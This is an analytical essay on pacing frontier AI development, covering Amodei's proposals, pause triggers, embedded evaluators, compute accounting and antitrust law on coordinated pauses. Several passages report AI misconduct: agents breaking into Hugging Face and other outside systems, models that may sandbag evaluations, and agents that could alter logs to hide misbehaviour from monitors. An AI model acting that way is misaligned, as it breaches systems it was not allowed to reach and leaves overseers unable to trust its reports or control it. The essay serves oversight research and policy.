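The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement came out shortly after the disclosure. It did not commit anyone to using the tools it asked for, and the signatories disagreed about what those tools should be. The Decoder reports that John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. Google's Danny Sawyer thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, saying that the world might need to pace development "at some point in the future" (quoted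 in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

On 3 September, five state lawmakers called on frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

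Amodei published his three-step plan nine days later:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

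Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. That was a promise to let outsiders watch its work, not a promise to slow down.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. He thought countries could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on testing models before release would be harder, setting a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and agreeing to a full pause hardest of all. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

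Over nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too. He also wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that this would be worth it, but he didn't say how much slower. Musk backed Amodei's call as well, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

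### The November sequel

On 30 November, Amodei gave figures for some of his proposals. His second essay sets out five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It also lists steps that Anthropic is taking without waiting for a law. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, describes most of the details in the table.

| Principle | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does now |
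|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training as well as release | Has agreed to hire an outside auditor under the White House accord |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside every frontier developer | Has begun working with them |
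| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or release past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks and holding back general release of new frontier models |

The last two rows describe real restraint, because Anthropic has given up something it could otherwise do. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, and no outsider can stop Anthropic from ending them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the training delay. Six weeks is a substantial delay because, by Amodei's account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

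In 2023, Alaga and Schuett worried that investors might threaten to withdraw their money from developers that promised to pause, though they thought companies could overcome this. Anthropic first sold shares to the public eleven days before its announcement, and the price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is some evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay, at least while the company's existing products stay on sale. It is little evidence of how they would react to a pause with no end date.

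Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how much delay the 14-day wait might add. If a system that nobody can stop is six model generations away, the waits add up to 84 days. He found this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. The same calculation with the proposed 60 to 90 days gives 12 to 18 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because they assume that research stops during each wait. Engineers can keep using the previous model, and the new one may be only somewhat better at research.

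### What should start a pause

The Hugging Face incident shows what can happen when a developer decides whether its own condition for pausing has been met. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether one had. Nolan reported in July that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed it. OpenAI did deactivate the unreleased model involved and restrict researchers' access to it.

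In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that leaves less room for judgement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a set of "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Loss measures how poorly it predicts. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and improving that probability to 1 in 8 lowers the perplexity to 8. Developers could each promise not to go below 8, for example, until they could understand and monitor their models to a stated standard.

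Loss can give early warning because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One weakness is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could therefore respect the limit and still make its model much better at hacking or AI research.

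Other measures address the fear of runaway self-improvement more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Developers could agree, for instance, to pause if AI did 90% of the research while people could review only 5% of what it did. They would still have to agree on those percentages and on how to count a unit of research.

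### What stops, and for how long

The simplest pause would cover only the largest training runs. But researchers could keep finding better training methods during the pause and apply them all at once when it ended, causing a sudden jump in capability. Alaga and Schuett therefore want restrictions that slow capability research as well as releases. This is difficult because some safety work also makes models more capable. They suggest letting safety research continue with limited data and computing power, and capping the capability gains it may produce.

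The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026) in June, described a narrower idea. The company with the top-ranked model would promise not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard opposes slowing down and offered this as what companies should do if they meant what they said. The promise would keep the leader from using its advantage to pull further ahead. But a second company only a few months behind could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, and the frontier would advance anyway. Amodei's waiting period restricts the leader similarly, but only temporarily, and a law would apply it to the second company as well.

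A pause of fixed length lets companies plan, but they may simply wait for it to end. A pause that lasts until they meet a safety condition gives them a reason to work on the problem. But if nobody knows how to meet the condition, the pause becomes an indefinite halt. Anthropic is trying both kinds. Its training delay has a minimum length, which the company can extend, while its pause on general releases lasts until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic argued in June that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and it adjudicates its own pauses. The legal waiting period Amodei proposes would give some of that power to a qualified agency, which could lengthen the wait substantially.

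Members would also need to agree on how to use the time during a pause. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A consortium could require this kind of effort and count it fairly easily, but it would have far more trouble judging whether members had learned to control a stronger model, which is the main purpose of a pause.

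### Whether a pause helps the least careful

If Alder, Birch and Cedar stop for five months, Dogwood, which has taken the fewest precautions, may catch up or take the lead. Anthropic raised this objection to its own proposal in June, and had raised a similar one in February when it dropped its promise to pause.

One answer is to make the pause conditional, so that nobody has to stop until every frontier developer does. Careful companies then can't fall behind by pausing. But one refusal releases all the others from their commitment, so Dogwood could prevent the pause just by staying out.

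Another answer is that the leaders could lose some of their lead and still be ahead. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up were overblown. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier models. The last of these reasons now looks wrong, and Amodei now says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week pause would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that. Since Alaga and Schuett's scheme calls for a pause every time a model fails, a few failures in one year could use up the rest. However, followers who train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models would have less to copy if the leaders stopped releasing new models.

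Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. This is persuasive if the main danger is loss of control, but less so if rivals speed up to take the lead. Anthropic argued in June that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less, because another would take the lead and the world would still have no process for deciding together. Gan's model supports a position between the two, because rivals in it slow down somewhat when one developer does. Anthropic's delay, due to last until at least January, may offer the first real evidence of how rivals respond.

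## Checking that members keep their commitments

Rivals can respond to Anthropic's delay only if they believe it is real, and a company that has paused training looks much like one that hasn't from outside. Its products stay on sale, its data centres keep drawing power and its engineers keep coming to work. Members of a consortium would want better evidence, and how hard that is to get depends on what they have promised to do.

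| Promise | What a checker needs to see | How a member could break it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| To share research and warnings | The company's internal findings, to compare with what it sent | Leave a finding out, or never write it down |
| To run a test | The test records and the exact model tested | Test one version and use another |
| To keep a safeguard in place | The live system, at times the company can't predict | Switch the safeguard off for staff or certain customers |
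| To slow training | Everything the company's computers do | Relabel the work, or rent chips elsewhere |
| To stop training | The same, plus partners and undeclared sites | Train through another firm |

Anyone can test a safeguard on a public product by trying to get past it. It is harder to check whether a company has shared the research it promised, because the checker has to find out what the company withheld. A promise to slow development is the hardest to check, because the evidence is inside the company.

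### Models that stay inside the company

A company can benefit from a model without releasing it by using it for its own research, where customers, rivals and testers who wait for a release can't see it. In July 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased system called Model 2, which outsiders know about because the company disclosed it, along with its score on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

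A promise to hold back releases may therefore not slow research, and could even speed it up, because chips that would have served customers could be used for experiments instead. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for adopting a "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

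Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though competitors, all let an outside organization, METR, study the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. The pilot study, done for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered a fixed four-week window and wasn't tied to a product launch. It is the closest thing so far to an inspection of a whole consortium, though METR assessed risk and not how fast the companies were developing AI.

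### Self-reports

A company knows more about its own systems than any outsider, and self-reports are easy to produce, but they can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, and found three. In August, staff gathering material for METR discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

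The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The result is reassuring, although it depends on Claude's judgement of the behaviour of Claude models. The outsiders had helped before they read anything, because preparing the files for them exposed the mistake.

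Companies also choose how to interpret what they report. Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning the error that had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

### Outside audits

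An auditor compares a company's account with the evidence behind it. METR has done this for Anthropic several times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw internal material, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff. The reviewers still had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith, and thought their methods would fail against a developer that tried to manipulate the review.

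Auditors can still reject a weak argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

An audit covers a limited period. It may establish that a company ran a certain test in March but miss an undeclared training run that starts in April. The auditors that the White House accord's signatories must hire by 31 December will have the same problem unless they keep monitoring the companies.

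### What METR could establish in October

METR's October 2026 review shows how much outsiders can learn from a company's own documents. It covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of 15 July. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It adds that if some misalignment has escaped notice, safeguards would probably limit the damage.

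In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

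The reviewers could judge whether the argument held together and which steps it depended on most. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers could not establish whether the report's account of training and testing was complete, because that account was all they saw. Their agreement also won't stay valid for long. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the next model needs a new argument. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

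### Evaluators inside the company

The October reviewers worked under older terms, without the access Amodei had promised to embedded evaluators in September. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products.

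The first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture would attack new models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

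METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and has begun talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into.

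Evaluators inside a company can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to people who disagree with those decisions, which makes a secret project riskier. They can still miss work at another site or a plan that managers keep off the company's systems. Six people can't read 481 million transcripts, so they need software to search them, and often another AI model. If an AI agent can alter the logs, the search may find nothing. According to its *Updates*, METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

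The first results of deeper access came on 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

The public learned of that possibility 113 days after the date the report covered. To enforce Anthropic's 14-day wait, an evaluator would have to report within days. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, and a company that can revise its own threshold can change it so that a breach no longer counts as one.

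The same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

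In any consortium, the members who most want to know whether a company such as Anthropic has slowed down will be its competitors, and the best evidence would help them develop AI faster. They would have to accept an evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

Other companies have not gone as far. OpenAI's Altman promised embedded evaluators in September. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misalignment. They found several new weaknesses, as did a similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring. Such exercises help a company find flaws to repair, but a three-week visit is too short to confirm a slowdown that lasts for months.

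### Staff who report what they see

Employees may know about a hidden project long before an auditor does. They also know when a test was a formality or a manager ignored a warning, which a log of computer use won't show. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for assessing serious risks, and requires large frontier developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These protections leave out many engineers who could notice a broken commitment. Protection can also depend on where someone works. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed companies for its safety index, it had to tell those with different whistleblowing policies in different regions which one to describe.

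A consortium could run its own reporting channel for employees who distrust their company's managers. It would work best against projects that involve many people. Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has an independent 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that somebody reports it is then 78% if 50 people know and 14% if five do. The 3% is invented, but the number of people who know matters because, as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

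### Counting what the chips do

An alternative is to keep accounts of computing power in the way that companies keep accounts of money. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a system with four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the time and, for research, the code and data.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else.
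3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as non-capability work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

In one illustration, pacing cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of a company's computing power and raises the share serving customers to 51%. The company keeps its chips and earns more from them, which could make this restriction easier to accept than one that leaves the chips idle.

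Some work improves both safety and capability, and a company with a 20% limit on capability research would have a strong reason to call such work safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They also want to ignore projects that use very little computing power, since auditors can't argue over how to classify every project.

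Dean and Larsen don't think the basic system could verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to cheat. They worry most about mislabelled work and about computing power that a company uses elsewhere and leaves out of its accounts. Some customers also forbid the company to keep their conversations, so an auditor can't read them to confirm that they are customer business. With extra checks, they argue, the error could fall to about 6% even against determined cheating. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a developer that reports using 20% for capabilities might be using 26%, or 30% more than it reports.

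Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation and said, when it proposed its three measurements, that it wants outside evaluators to monitor the figures. Other developers could adopt the same categories without waiting for an agreement to slow down, which would give auditors a baseline from before anyone had a reason to distort it.

### Why a fixed cap leaks

A fixed cap on computing power would not work for long, even if every developer reported its use honestly, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, if every developer agreed never to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic steps of arithmetic), within a year they could stay under the cap and still match a model that would have needed about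 6 × 10²⁶ operations when they agreed to it.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap buys, measured in operations at the starting efficiency | 1 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 36 × 10²⁶ |
| The cap that would hold the result steady | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer that keeps to a fixed cap on computing power can, after two years, train a model that would have needed 36 times the cap at the start. To prevent this, members would have to cut the cap by about 14% every month, and they would have to guess the rate of progress in advance. If they cut the cap to a sixth each year and efficiency rises ninefold, the models they can build still improve, as though the cap had grown by half each year. If efficiency rises only threefold, the cap becomes twice as strict each year as they intended.

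Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 uses that threshold to define a frontier model.

A cap on computing power for research as a whole should lose its effect more slowly than a cap on single training runs, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But efficiency gains would still weaken the cap. Cutting capability research from 66% of a company's chips to 20% reduces its computing power by a factor of 3.3. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year and the company bought no more chips, it would make up that loss in eight months. It would probably take longer, since the smaller research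 budget would slow the efficiency gains, but nobody knows by how much.

### Measuring the models instead

Members could instead limit what their models achieve, regardless of the resources used to build them. OpenAI has proposed one such limit, on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought this was a much better direction than counting computing power alone, because loss reflects gains in efficiency.

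Loss does not measure other gains. The table combines figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's response. A higher score on the index means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.90 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, even though o3 was more capable, largely because of reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also rose from 130 to 140 on the index with almost the same loss. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss such advances. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's data, pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,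 so a limit on loss would have detected almost no progress. Pretraining has improved quickly since, so the measure is more useful now than it would have been in 2025.

Kaplan also points out that companies can shift the number by changing how they set up the training or format the test, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic adds that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so for now outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not the values.

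Anthropic prefers to combine several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data on them with OpenAI and others. A developer that shifted effort from one kind of training to another would find it harder to keep all of these measures low than to keep one low.

Limits based on capability scores also have weaknesses. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so a gain of ten points may be a small improvement at one point on the scale and a huge one at another. This undermines a limit on how fast capability may rise, such as ten points a year. It is less of a problem for a rule that members stop at 160 until they meet a safety condition, because that rule only needs the scale to rank models correctly. A company could also deliberately make a strong model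 score poorly, or the model could underperform on purpose, so an evaluator would have to run the tests with full access to the model and try hard to elicit its best performance.

### Who the evaluators depend on

Every method so far requires the other members to trust someone's word. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and Accenture is the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture also advises businesses on adopting AI, so a damning report could hurt its sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money, which doesn't yet exist for this purpose.

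METR has other sources of money, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, nevertheless firmly concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR also has a small staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

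METR's record partly answers the charge about friendship. In May and October it published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and Anthropic could have blocked the October publication. The charge about power is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic invited METR in and no law requires it to let METR stay. METR also can't stop a training run. An evaluator who knows this may, without being asked, soften a judgement to keep their access.

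A consortium could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. Members could pay for evaluations through a common fund, and the standards body could assign evaluators to companies, rotate them and require its consent before a company dismisses one. The shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing would be in a similar position. Because the evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, this arrangement would help when one member cheats but not when all the members want a lenient result. Only legislation like that proposed by Amodei would make the evaluators' position independent of the companies.

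Making evaluators independent won't improve the tests they run. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science as well as about who does the testing. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly argued, in response to METR's arrival at Anthropic, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### What a halt would need to check

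A halt would eliminate some of these disputes. If nobody may train a frontier model, inspectors don't need to decide whether an experiment was for safety or capability, and one large training run is enough to prove a violation. Westover and Sheffield accept that the simplest and most robust definition of capability work would include everything an AI company does. They reject it because they want companies to be able to use their remaining chips for safety research and to serve customers.

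A halt that allowed existing products to stay on sale would still leave most of the chips running. Inspectors would have to check that machines answering customers' questions weren't also training a new model. Answering and training can look alike, because in reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones.

The greater difficulty is that a halt also has to cover developers and governments that never agreed to it, while embedded evaluators work in companies that have let them in. Inspectors would need to trace chips and look for undeclared data centres, and rising training efficiency would make this harder, just as it makes a cap less effective. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a forbidden model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,700 next year and 280 the year after, and a site that small is far easier to hide. The halt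 could slow that trend by also stopping research on training methods, but much of that research needs only small experiments, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them all. A consortium would be no better at finding a hidden site abroad, although it promises to check only its own members.

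## What competition law allows

Competition law might stop developers from making some promises to one another, even if they could check perfectly that the promises were kept. Customers usually gain when companies race to bring out better products, so an agreement between rivals to stop racing is very risky under US law. Most of what a safety consortium would do is probably legal, but an agreed slowdown is the most likely to be illegal.

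### How US law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff first has to prove that the companies agreed. The agreement needn't be written down, but companies that separately make the same decision haven't broken Section 1, even if each expected the others to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies because the plaintiffs had described little more than parallel behaviour.

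If there was an agreement, the court usually applies one of two tests. Under the per se rule, it condemns agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, whatever the companies' reasons. Under the rule of reason, it weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Courts use the rule of reason in most antitrust cases, as Felstead notes. They occasionally take a "quick look" instead when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an arrangement would hurt customers.

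The test a court applies can decide the case. Under the per se rule, three developers that had agreed to stop training couldn't defend themselves by proving that their models were dangerous, but under the rule of reason they could at least argue that the pause helped competition.

A consortium could face antitrust suits even if the administration in Washington supports it. The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones, but state attorneys general and customers can sue too. Customers who win recover three times their loss. If an illegal slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, the damages would be $600 million, and any one of the companies could be liable for the whole sum.

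### Testing, warnings, research and standards

Felstead thinks that testing rivals' models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety tests are unlikely to raise serious concerns. Felstead also thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation under the rule of reason, though the details of each activity still matter.

| Activity | Likely test | What could make it illegal |
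|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Rule of reason | Testers pass on a rival's launch dates or product plans |
| Warnings | Rule of reason | Messages include prices, customer data or launch dates |
| Joint research | Rule of reason | Members divide up customers as well as research topics |
| Safety standards | Rule of reason | Rules set prices or shut out competitors |
| Agreed pause | Possibly per se | The pause itself limits output |

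Joint tests carry the most antitrust risk when they cover unreleased models, because the testers learn what a rival is about to sell. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Companies could reduce the risk by using an outside tester who tells the other members only about dangerous failures.

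A warning that certain wording gets past a model's filters has little to do with competition. But if the sender adds that it will fix the flaw before a launch on 3 May, its rivals learn the launch date and can plan around it. Exchanging commercial information like this can help companies coordinate without a formal agreement.

Members can divide research topics fairly safely, with one company designing biology tests while another designs hacking tests. But if two developers agreed to divide customers, with one serving businesses and the other consumers, courts would typically condemn the agreement per se, even if the aim was to avoid duplicating each other's work.

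A good cause wouldn't excuse price fixing. Felstead gives the example of leading developers that agree not to undercut one another's prices so that they can all afford safety research. The members of a standards body can probably agree on what an audit must cover, but they shouldn't agree on how much to add to subscription prices to pay for it.

A safety standard restricts what members sell, but it can also help customers compare products. Courts are less lenient if the founders use it to exclude competitors, which critics fear will happen with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A minimum testing period is harder to judge. If members must test every model for four weeks, they may all release models four weeks later than they otherwise would. A court would probably want evidence that testers need that long, since companies could also use the rule to reduce the pressure to release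 quickly.

### The four versions of a coordinated pause

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers stop work when one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead finds that the scheme's four versions differ in legal risk.

Voluntary pauses carry little antitrust risk if each developer decides independently, because there is then no agreement. If the chief executives had privately assured one another that they would all stop, a court could find that their separate announcements were part of an agreement.

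A contract between developers carries the most risk because they would be promising to limit the research, development and supply of competing products. A court could easily see that as a plain restriction on output.

A shared auditor makes the scheme easier to defend, since each developer contracts only with the auditor. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would give the companies an arguable case for judging the scheme under the rule of reason.

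Separate contracts wouldn't rule out a claim that developers had conspired. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent several film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients. The distributors largely did what the chain asked, and the Supreme Court concluded that they had conspired, although there was no direct evidence of an agreement among them. Developers that each hired the same auditor, knowing that their rivals were accepting the same terms, could face a similar argument.

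The fourth version, a pause required by law, doesn't violate antitrust law, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. Encouragement from officials doesn't give companies the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known of their programme to raise gasoline prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House told SAFA's founders to agree on standards among themselves, but neither that advice nor the accord that six companies signed in September protects them from a lawsuit.

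Felstead also applies the law to OpenAI's charter, which promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI and to assist it instead. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it needs the rival's consent to assist it, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that such an agreement may never arise.

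### Whether safety can justify a limit on output

Two Supreme Court decisions dominate the argument over an agreed pause. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the association that runs US college sport had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court wrote that agreements to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, without any inquiry into their effects. It considered the association's justifications because teams must agree on some rules to play at all, but still ruled against the association.

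Developers could ask for the same fuller hearing. Courts have also hesitated to apply the per se rule to types of arrangements they had little experience with, and a pause triggered by a failed safety test would be new to them.

The comparison with football is fairly weak, though. One team can't play a match alone, whereas each developer already builds and sells models without its rivals' help. Developers would have to argue that they can't supply *safe* AI separately, because racing makes them cut precautions. The customers' lawyers could respond by citing each company's own statements about how safe and reliable its models are.

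A fuller hearing might not help developers much because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would produce cheap, badly designed structures and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy and reasoning that Congress had decided competition was beneficial and judges weren't free to find it too dangerous for one industry.

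The case for a pause is uncomfortably close to the engineers' defence, since both rest on the claim that competition leads to dangerous shortcuts. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the argument that AI is different. The possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies, so a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that starts only after a failed test.

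The scale of the harm and the narrowness of the restriction distinguish a pause from the engineers' rule better than harm to outsiders alone, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The engineers' rule covered every project, however safe, while a well-designed pause would cover only models that had failed a test and others like them. On this reasoning, a limit on the pace of all frontier development would be harder to defend than a pause aimed at one dangerous ability.

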